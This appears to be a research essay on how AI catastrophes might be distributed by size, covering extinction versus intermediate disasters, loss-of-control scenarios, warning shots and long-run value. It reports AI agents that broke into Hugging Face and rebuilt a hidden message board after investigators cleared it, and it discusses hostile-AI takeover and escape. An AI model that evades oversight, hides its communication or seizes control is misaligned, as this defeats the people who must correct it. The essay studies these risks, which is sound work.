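If the barriers were treated as independent, the chance of passing them all would be 1.8%, less than a quarter of the correct figure. That is the product of the average chance of becoming global, 18%, and the average chance of passing the last barrier, 9.9% over all 1,000 catastrophes. The error comes from using the same e before and after a catastrophe has become global. Hostile AI makes up a tenth of all the catastrophes but half of the global ones, which raises e to about 45% at that stage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define e for a single hazard,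 which avoids this error, but they say they have not considered interactions between barriers.

Even in this example, 918 of the 1,000 catastrophes leave survivors. To make extinction the likelier outcome, the share h of catastrophes that come from a hostile AI would have to satisfy

0.81h + 0.001(1 − h) > 0.5

which means that h is above 62%. If the hostile AI never failed, the share would still have to be about half.

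Showing that extinction is more likely than an intermediate catastrophe requires arguing both that a hostile AI would kill everyone and that hostile AI would cause most of the disasters with a million deaths or more. If such an AI would wait until it could win, it would rarely cause an intermediate catastrophe through a failed attempt, but wars, engineered diseases or accidents could still cause one in the meantime. Michael Dickens expects superintelligence to kill either everyone or no one, so he must also think those other disasters are unlikely, at least at the sizes being compared.

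### Whether the survivors recover

A disaster could leave millions of people alive and still cause extinction if they could not feed themselves, so some catastrophes that seem intermediate might belong at the extinction end of the distribution.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez judges that extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but roads, power lines and the climate were unharmed, very unlikely if 90% died in something like a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died. Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

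The main reasons are leftover supplies and distance. Food stocks would give people between a year and a decade to learn farming or fishing, and between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom already know how to live without modern systems. Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought that finished one group would spare others. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

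0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000

Rodriguez warns that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A hostile AI would link them. If there is a 5% chance that something is hunting the survivors and can find them all, the probability of extinction is about 5%, and the 1 in 3,000 adds almost nothing to it. The same evidence therefore indicates that extinction is very unlikely after an accident, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of extinction after a takeover.

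Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, worries more about what follows a disaster than about the initial damage. Modern societies depend on specialised systems for power, water, food and transport, and a long failure in one can bring down the rest. People also cooperate partly because they expect to need one another later, and a severe crisis weakens that reason. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to stay alive. Others then expect to get away with theft, and people stop investing in anything a thief could take.

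As possible evidence, Hanson notes that the tail index for earthquakes is about 1 for the energy released but only 0.41 for deaths. If deaths depended on energy alone, ten times the energy would mean about 275 times the deaths. Hanson says social collapse may explain the gap but doesn't have to. Deaths also depend heavily on where an earthquake strikes, since a small one in an empty desert kills nobody.

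Hanson then extends the power law for war deaths to the whole population in two ways. Let S be the strength of a disaster, measured as the number of deaths the power law would give if there were no limit, and let T be the population. In the first version, deaths D are simply the smaller of the two:

D = min(S, T)

(The 2007 draft prints "max", which can't be right, because every disaster would then kill everyone.) This is the earlier option of a power law that doesn't weaken for the largest disasters, and it gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year.

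The second version allows for people who are much harder to kill than others because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Rearranging gives the number of people left alive, L:

L = T² / (S + T)

To leave only 100 people out of 8 billion, a disaster would need a strength of about 80 million times the population. Under the bending curve that Cirillo and Taleb used for wars, a strength of 18 times the population would be enough. In Hanson's softer version, the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people, which Hanson counts as extinction, is 1 in 500,000 a year. An assumption about how much people differ lowers the risk by a factor of 500, and there is almost no evidence for that assumption at that scale.

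Extinction is not more likely than an intermediate catastrophe in either version. With Hanson's index of 0.41 for war deaths, even the first version implies that for each disaster that kills everyone, about 39 kill at least a million people but leave survivors.

The social collapse Hanson describes also seems to matter for extinction only after a disaster has killed almost everyone. The softer version, in a part Hanson calls speculative, implies that only one in fifty of the disaster's survivors would also survive the collapse. If humanity needs 100 people living near one another, about 5,000 would have to survive the initial disaster. That is close to the bottom of Rodriguez's range, although the two analyses reach it differently. (If the survivors were scattered and unable to meet, Hanson thinks many thousands might be needed.) Collapse could turn a disaster that killed 99.9999% of people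 into extinction, but on these figures it would rarely do so after one that killed half.

A second disaster might kill the people who survived the first. Rodriguez sets that possibility aside, while The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that a surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller example of one disaster contributing to another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion kept the planes from using separate routes to taxi and take off. The attack alone would have killed far fewer people.

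### Losing control by degrees

Accidents, misuse and war fill the middle of the distribution without any loss of control. There may also be intermediate cases in which people do lose control of an AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected 12 scenarios from earlier work and placed them on two axes. One is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They sort the scenarios into three degrees:

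| Degree | Harm | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Too small to count as a national-level event under US government criteria | Fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible, such as extinction | No |

The middle row describes an outcome that an all-or-nothing forecast excludes, in which an AI does enormous damage before people contain it. An AI could do this without being hostile. Stix and colleagues expect that AI would still sometimes malfunction even if developers worked out how to give it acceptable goals.

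The scheme shows that bounded cases are conceivable, but not how likely they are. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, and the number of scenarios of each kind depends on what earlier writers found interesting. The axes run from 0 to 100 on an arbitrary scale, with economic impact as a stand-in, so the distances between the points can't be used to estimate a tail index.

A survey of definitions found that they differ on whether a loss of control must be irreversible. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require this, but the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* and several other documents require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the stricter definitions, an AI that escaped, killed a million people and was then shut down would not count as a loss of control. Someone who uses such a definition will find the middle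 of the distribution nearly empty because it excludes catastrophes in which people could clearly regain control.

The top of the scale has a similar difficulty. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups together events that kill all or almost all humans. This is sensible for prevention, but a disaster that spared a few million people would count as omnicide in the taxonomy and as an intermediate catastrophe in a strict comparison with extinction. Stix and colleagues leave out futures in which people lose power over the world but stay alive, because the outcome is so uncertain. Their scheme has no obvious place for a takeover like the one the Existential Risk Observatory describes, which causes few deaths at first but cannot be reversed.

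### When moderate harms add up

The discussion so far has treated each disaster as a separate event with its own death toll. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this overlooks an important route to the worst outcomes. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

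Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2035. People can't tell AI-made fakes from real recordings, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading algorithms make markets unstable. None of these threatens humanity on its own. Then AI-driven cyberattacks black out parts of three continents. The already fragile markets collapse, people who no longer trust the news or their governments can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

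The two hypotheses assume different connections between AI and the rest of society. A decisive catastrophe requires one system that has access to almost everything and can override attempts to stop it. An accumulative catastrophe requires only that some important sectors depend on AI and that trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.

A small model shows why a curve of event sizes would miss this. Suppose each AI disruption uses up 10 points of a society's resilience, and the society repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage every year. Collapse comes at 80 points. With one disruption a year, the damage D just after each one follows

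D(next year) = 0.8 × D(this year) + 10

and levels off at 50, so the society never collapses. With two a year, the damage heads towards 100 and passes 80 in the eighth year. The disruptions are all the same size in both societies, so their exceedance curves for single events are identical until the collapse. What differs is how often disruptions come compared with how fast people repair the damage.

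Adding up the deaths would not solve the problem, because the total may stay close to zero for years if the disruptions consist of lost trust, stolen data and unstable markets. The stage model can also fail to capture the problem, because it gives each hazard fixed values of g and e. In the society with two disruptions a year, the chance that a blackout becomes a global catastrophe keeps rising, even though the blackouts get no worse.

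A record of deaths could then look much like an all-or-nothing forecast, with a long series of incidents that killed few people or none, followed by one that killed a very large number. A reader might conclude that AI had suddenly become dangerous, even though the danger had been growing in a quantity that nobody plotted.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered. A permanent collapse would require something to prevent recovery for an extremely long time. Hanson estimates that even 100 survivors living together could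 lead humanity back to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years, once they could share innovations as early farmers did.

Kasirzadeh also sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative route less likely than the decisive one. A lack of reasons to rank them is not evidence that they are equally likely, and the paper describes a scenario without estimating its probability. Still, the hypothesis shows that intermediate catastrophes and extinction are not always alternatives, since several intermediate catastrophes could raise the chance of extinction. However, the evidence on survivors suggests that even after such catastrophes had weakened society, extinction would require a further, much more lethal event.

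Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations of how harms in different parts of society reinforce one another. To give these simulations realistic numbers, researchers would have to measure how long banks, power grids and public trust take to recover after each disruption, and whether the next one comes before they have recovered. The severity ratings in today's incident records don't measure recovery.

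## Would a smaller AI disaster make a larger one less likely?

Small AI disasters could wear a society down until it collapses. They could also frighten people into making AI safer, as some members of the 2026 expert panel expected. If those members are right, the chance of an extreme disaster depends partly on whether a moderate one has already happened. A harmful AI event short of catastrophe is called a warning shot if it makes people take larger AI risks more seriously.

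A model with two periods shows how much warnings could matter. In the first period, a moderate disaster happens with probability p. In the second, an extreme disaster has probability q if there has been no moderate one. If there has, people react and cut that probability by a fraction r. The overall chance of an extreme disaster is

(1 − p) × q + p × q × (1 − r) = q × (1 − pr)

In the table, q is 10%. The escalation probability is the chance of an extreme disaster, given that at least one of the two disasters happens.

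| Chance of a moderate disaster (p) | Cut in later risk (r) | Moderate disaster only | Extreme disaster | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5% | 10% | 69% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.95% | 9.55% | 66% |
| 50% | 0 | 45% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 47.5% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 49.5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 89.1% | 1.9% | 2% |

When p is 5%, even a reaction that removes nine-tenths of the danger makes almost no difference, because 95% of the time there is no smaller disaster to react to. Someone who expects hostile AI to wait until it can win, with few other disasters before then, should therefore expect little help from warning shots, while someone who expects disasters of every size can hope for a lot. Taking human reactions into account therefore widens the gap between the two forecasts.

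The fraction r can also be negative. If a government saw AI devastate an enemy's army and rushed to build something stronger, the later risk might rise by half. With p at 50%, the chance of an extreme disaster would then be 12.5%.

A moderate disaster is also evidence that AI is dangerous, so people who have had one and reacted to it may still be at greater risk than people who haven't. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly safe (p = 5%, q = 1%) or dangerous (p = 50%, q = 19%). After a moderate disaster, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 91%, and the chance of an extreme disaster would be about 17% if nobody reacted. A reaction that halved this risk would reduce it to 8.7%, which is still higher than the 7.2% chance after a quiet first period.

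### Why the reaction might be strong or weak

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, treats accidents as one possible route to a worldwide ban on more powerful AI. An accident could convince people who doubted the danger. It could also give rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the ability that caused the accident.

Larger accidents persuade more people but are less likely. The tail index determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they get deadlier. With an index of 0.6, close to those for wars and epidemics, accidents at least ten times as deadly are a quarter as common, so they reduce the later risk more only if people react more than four times as strongly. With the panel's much lower index of 0.18, a reaction one and a half times as strong would be enough.

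Governments may take the risk from AI seriously before it has killed anyone. They took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and a superhuman AI would threaten politicians' own lives as well as their voters'. Cappelen and colleagues think a near miss might be enough if people could see how close it had come to disaster.

They also list two conditions that a weak AI is unlikely to meet: the accident must clearly be the AI's doing, and there must be no easy way to fix the system. A weak AI can usually do great harm only if someone has given it dangerous access or used it as a weapon, so investigators will find a human mistake and may well be right to blame it. The natural remedy is then to restrict access or punish the culprit, but that might not stop a stronger system that could get the access for itself.

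Even people who agree about the cause of a disaster may not act. Each developer gains from carrying on while its rivals stop, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to give up. If harm grows slowly, there may never be a moment when everyone notices it.

### Pandemics, weapons and cyberattacks

If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic, few people might connect the pandemic with AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and have never settled where the 1918 flu began. A pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. An AI company's records could contain the proof, but a careful attacker would split the work between accounts or run a downloadable model privately. AI would probably also help develop the vaccine, and people could end up citing the pandemic as a reason to build more AI.

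Military events are easier to trace to AI, but the side that gains from them sees them as an advantage rather than a warning. Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic vehicles with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers will probably ask for more machines. The shift to machines has also been gradual. When Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned vehicles in April 2026, the world mostly treated it as defence industry news.

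Cyberattacks seem the most promising of the three as warnings, because autonomous agents often leave signs such as inhuman speed. How strongly people react depends on how much an attack disrupts their daily lives. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and the White House had to respond to the resulting fuel shortages and panic buying. Neither attack used AI agents. If a future attack did, companies would probably buy more AI to defend themselves.

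A failed attack in Mexico shows how easily attention can move from AI to ordinary security. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution other utilities can take without forming any view about AI.

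### What earlier disasters changed

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured no one, yet Cappelen and colleagues note that nobody has since built an American nuclear power plant from scratch. (The two reactors that started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were added to an existing plant.) The accident doesn't fully explain this, because American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before it happened. By contrast, people keep buying larger cars, even though cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills roughly 7 million.

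Three Mile Island did not prevent a larger disaster elsewhere. Chernobyl followed seven years later, in a Soviet reactor that had a different design and was outside American regulators' control. Even where the reforms applied, they may have reduced moderate accidents without reducing extreme ones, as the cost data from Wheatley and colleagues suggest. A single r for the whole world also leaves out differences between countries. If one country reacts strongly to an AI accident and another ignores it, the second country's AI can still cause an extreme disaster.

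After Chernobyl, people blamed nuclear technology as a whole more than the Soviet designers and operators. Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year and had closed all its reactors by 1990, though none was of the Chernobyl type. This is a counterexample to the claim that people will always blame something other than the technology. It also shows that a strong reaction can be misdirected. Where utilities burned coal instead, the reaction probably caused deaths.

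Aviation has a better record of learning from accidents, though sometimes only after a second one. When two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and killed 128 people, Congress responded within about two years by creating a national aviation agency. But after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, American regulators told pilots how to handle the fault and let the plane keep flying. A single crash left room for other explanations, and some of the early attention went to the airline's maintenance and its crew. A second crash less than five months later removed most of those explanations, and only then did regulators around the world ground the plane. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

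COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, far more than any nuclear or aviation accident, and the changes since then seem small by comparison. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, but postponed the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines. That month, the US government ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful. Governments have done much less about cheap protections such as monitoring sewage for new diseases or disinfecting indoor air. COVID-19 may not count as a warning shot even for pandemics, if a warning shot has to change the minds of most people who had doubted the danger.

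Mass unemployment might serve as a warning without anyone dying. The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could create enough unrest to bring about a ban on more capable AI. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt this, because they know of no good case in which such unrest permanently stopped automation. New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol has lasted, but the Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in China.

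### After the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents killed nobody, but politicians reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*.

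The public might never have heard about the break-in. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said an earlier version would have covered the break-in, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". OpenAI could learn from those incidents, but lawmakers couldn't without hearing about them.

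OpenAI had a warning of its own and misread it. Muncaster reports that on 5 July the company opened a security investigation that happened to clear the message board its agents were using. The investigators didn't know the board existed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. In the model's terms, the first incident occurred, but r was close to zero because nobody understood the cause.

California acted first. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that provides for independent organisations to assess new frontier models and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* gives their deadlines as January 2028 and January 2029, and notes that neither law requires a kill switch. Politicians tend to respond to a crisis with whatever proposals are ready, and legislators had introduced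 both bills in 2025, so the break-in can at most have helped them pass.

Congress moved quickly and then slowed down. LaCasse relays a report that three senators from both parties began work on a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might cause extinction. If that is right, the resignation did more than the hack to start the talks. The senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

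At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said, "These are our warning shots." Joni Ernst, a Republican, answered the case for slowing down by saying that China wouldn't pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely. Liu's account suggests that the senators agreed more about the danger than about whether America could safely act alone.

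By early December, Congress had stronger proposals than before the break-in. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with tests for advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models. One was still a discussion draft, and none was law. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

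The response to alarming capabilities has focused more on defence. Hashim and colleagues report that after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. Stronger cryptography will protect people from one kind of attack, whoever carries it out, but it won't make the next model less capable.

Some people already blame AI's makers instead of the AI. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that humans had designed the experiment and lowered the guardrails. In October, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that the early reports had exaggerated the danger. This is the predicted reaction to an accident with a weak AI. So far it hasn't stopped the bills, perhaps because a company's failure to contain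 its own agents is also a reason for regulation.

OpenAI has also asked for rules. LaCasse reports that the company lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI gives up little by promising this unless a rival is about to overtake it.

### Could preventing small disasters make things worse?

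If small disasters lead people to prevent large ones, then preventing the small ones makes large ones more likely. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) turn this worry into an argument against many safety measures in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall from a height where she will only break a few bones.

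The version for AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point fail badly, which the paper defines as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Together, these claims imply that safety measures make moderate harm less likely and extreme harm more likely. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution, since sterilising one scalpel doesn't make the next one more dangerous.

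Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer or an off switch, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. AI could help with safety too, but its power to do harm would grow at the same time. Even if safety kept pace with that power on average, it would sometimes fall behind.

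Another reply is that AI will fail but the second premise is false, because people can take measures to limit the damage. The philosophers answer that these measures depend on the same fallible people and machines, and may also delay the first failure until AI is stronger. They concede that some measures could both delay a failure and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell.

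The most damaging reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving the village would make the first successful attack much deadlier, yet we should obviously save it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree, but they answer that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters are coming, and that destroying the village might lead the town to improve its security.

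That answer makes the argument depend on r. A fall ends the climb, but an AI failure doesn't stop anything unless people react to it. If they don't, preventing the early failure simply saves lives. The paper also expresses doubt that people would learn enough from failures to make later AI safe, and the stronger that doubt is, the less reason there is to want an early failure.

The two-period model can put a number on the trade-off. Suppose a safety measure prevents every moderate disaster and also cuts the later risk by a fraction s. The chance of an extreme disaster changes from q(1 − pr) to q(1 − s), so the measure reduces it whenever

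s > pr

If p and r are both 50%, the measure has to cut the later risk by more than 25%. If p is 5% and r is still 50%, the cut only has to exceed 2.5%. The climbing argument is therefore weakest in an all-or-nothing world, where there are few early failures to prevent, and strongest where moderate disasters are common and people learn a lot from them. The first premise, that failure is certain, in effect sets s to zero, so the measure increases the chance of an extreme disaster whenever r is positive.

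A reader on LessWrong objected that the paper overlooks the main safety proposal, which is to pause or halt AI development. A halt would stop AI from becoming more capable, so the paper's third premise is false in that case.

*AI Survival Stories* describes a similar problem. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody intervenes in AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. The paper proposes "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident that happens into a ban on dangerous research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that this does not support causing accidents. In the model, accident leveraging raises r without changing p. With p fixed at 50% and q at 10%, raising r from 20% to 60% cuts the chance of an extreme disaster from 9% to 7%.

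## Does the shape change if harm means a worse long-run future?

An AI disaster could kill billions of people but do little lasting damage if the survivors rebuilt. An AI could also take control of the world, kill hardly anyone, and permanently leave humanity with no say over its future. The first outcome is near the top of a scale of deaths and the second is near the bottom, but their order is reversed on a scale of lost long-run value.

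Philosophers use the term existential catastrophe for human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives examples such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a takeover in which a superintelligent AI keeps some people alive, as people have done with giant pandas.

Changing the measure can turn a smooth distribution into a two-peaked one. If 1,000 disasters each kill at least a million people, and their sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 0.6, about five of them kill everyone and the other 995 have death tolls spread across the range in between. If even 100 survivors could restore today's population within 20,000 years, as Hanson estimated, each of those 995 disasters removes at most about 2% of a future that lasts a million years. Measured by long-run value, 995 disasters cause almost no loss,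 five cause total loss, and none fall in between. This assumes that the rebuilt civilisation would be as good as the one it replaced.

### Why some people expect all or nothing

Lovre's *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects the usual story on LessWrong. In that story, someone builds an extremely powerful AI. If people have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI acceptable goals, the result is close to utopia. If they haven't, everyone dies. The distribution of future value therefore has one peak near 0% and another near 100%.

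A more careful version, which doesn't require anyone to die, assumes that an advanced civilisation could use the resources of many star systems, and that value is roughly proportional to the resources spent on producing good things. A civilisation that worked out what was good and pursued it would then come close to the best possible future, while one that pursued anything else would produce almost nothing good, because it would do so only by accident. A future would fall in between only if several powers with different aims shared the resources. People who hold the binary view think this is unlikely, because they expect either one power to win or all the powers to end up agreeing.

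The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule that suits this picture, called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, shows how the rule follows. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it, and count a catastrophe as zero. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the expected value of the future changes by

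(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. If all surviving futures are about equally good, K₁ equals K₀ and the second term vanishes. The best action is then the one that raises P the most.

If surviving futures differ, the rule can recommend something harmful. Forethought imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make every later period 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. If the future without it is worth 100, the change is

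(1.00 − 0.99) × 100 + 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −4

Following Maxipok still means choosing the world government, but on these numbers it would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. Bostrom acknowledged that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good.

### Surviving futures that fall short

Lovre expects the future to look more like the present, as a compromise between many people and groups, and gives four reasons. AI will probably improve gradually, so before any system could permanently disempower humanity, weaker ones will have changed the world and, on balance, made it more resilient. AI could be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything. Alignment may be fairly easy, but people probably won't use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals. Trading with AIs may also be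 easier than many writers suppose.

These are brief opinions with little supporting argument, and they affect the distribution differently. Gradual progress mainly makes a catastrophe less likely, which would shrink the lower peak. The doubt about ambitious goals lowers the upper peak, because even with safe AI, people could settle for much less than they could have had.

Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would move towards the best one over time. In a related argument about wealth, a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral aims. If f levels off and g doesn't, an enormously rich person will spend almost everything on moral aims. Forethought replies that those aims may be mistaken, and that someone might, for example, fill a galaxy with temples to their favourite god. A permanent dictator could also learn what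 was good and not care, or avoid finding out.

The distribution could also have an upper peak if value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy people on a healthy Earth are almost as good as anything could be, most futures in which humanity survives might come close to that ceiling. But Forethought finds a matching floor hard to believe, since ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. Without a floor, bad futures could be spread over an enormous range instead of clustering near zero.

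A third possibility is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. Forethought is undecided about this. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that intensity has a heavy tail. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus.

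Even if the best use is that much better, groups with different values might divide the resources. If those who pursue the best use control 30% of the reachable universe, the future has about 30% of its possible value. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) links this outcome to a world where defence is easier than attack. No group could then conquer the others, and the division could last.

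William MacAskill also argues that survival may bring only a small part of what was possible. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great one has at least 50%. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) compares the search for a near-best future to an expedition to an uninhabited island, which is more likely to succeed if the island is large or the crew navigates well.

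In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the value of the future as a product of factors, which would mean that few possible futures come close to the best one. Suppose there are three independent factors, such as how many people live, how good their lives are and how well they treat other beings. If each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% of its best level, the product is at least half of the maximum about 3% of the time, at least nine-tenths less than once in 5,000 times, and below a tenth about 60% of the time.

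That distribution has a single peak near zero. If MacAskill is right about this, the upper peak mostly disappears, and many surviving futures are close in value to extinction. This also weakens the case for Maxipok. The surviving futures in the example average 12.5% of the maximum value. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, removing all the risk raises the expected value from 10% to 12.5%, but so does raising the average surviving future to 15.6%. MacAskill's series argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring its survival (Brobin, 2026, *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*).

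A comment on *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker all-or-nothing view, in which most of the mistakes people could lock in for the long run would make the future less than a tenth as good. Avoiding near-worthless futures would then still be the top priority, but many of those futures would contain plenty of living people.

### A smooth curve that looks binary

The choice of axis matters as much for value as it does for deaths. A comment on *How binary is longterm value* gives the example of a lognormal distribution with a median near 10¹⁵ and a 95th percentile around 10⁴². On a logarithmic axis, this is a single bell curve. But if we measure value as a share of 10⁴², 94% of the probability is below 1%, 5% is above 100%, and about 1% is in between.

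Maxipok doesn't follow from the gap, even though the gap seems to support it, because the top 5% of these futures differ enormously in value. The 99th percentile is about 10⁵³, a hundred billion times the 95th, so improving a future already in the top group could matter more than getting into that group.

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the tails of the distribution may be so heavy that it has no average. Anyone who ranked actions by expected value alone would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, whether or not the distribution had two peaks.

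### Takeover without extinction

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for the death of most people within ten years of powerful AI, and for irreversible damage to humanity's future. The takeover figure is 22%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows that it combines 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for later AI that other AI builds. Christiano's numbers divide the future into five outcomes:

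| Outcome | Probability | Most people die? | Future irreversibly damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most people | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| AI takeover that leaves most people alive | 11% | No | Yes |
| Mass death without a takeover, such as from war | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No |

Christiano put the chance that most people die at 20% and the chance of a damaged future at 46%, and 26 of those 46 points are outcomes in which most people live. The second row comes from subtraction and may include some takeovers that kill most people more than ten years after powerful AI. Christiano warned that his numbers were rough guesses and changed from day to day.

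Takeover could therefore fall at many points on the scale of deaths. Christiano assigns half of his takeover probability to outcomes with more than four billion deaths, and the other half could be anywhere below that. On the scale of long-run value, all takeover outcomes might be close to zero, or some might be well above zero if the AI left people a useful share of the world's resources. Christiano gave no probabilities for how bad each damaged future would be, so we can't tell from his estimates whether the distribution of long-run value has two peaks.

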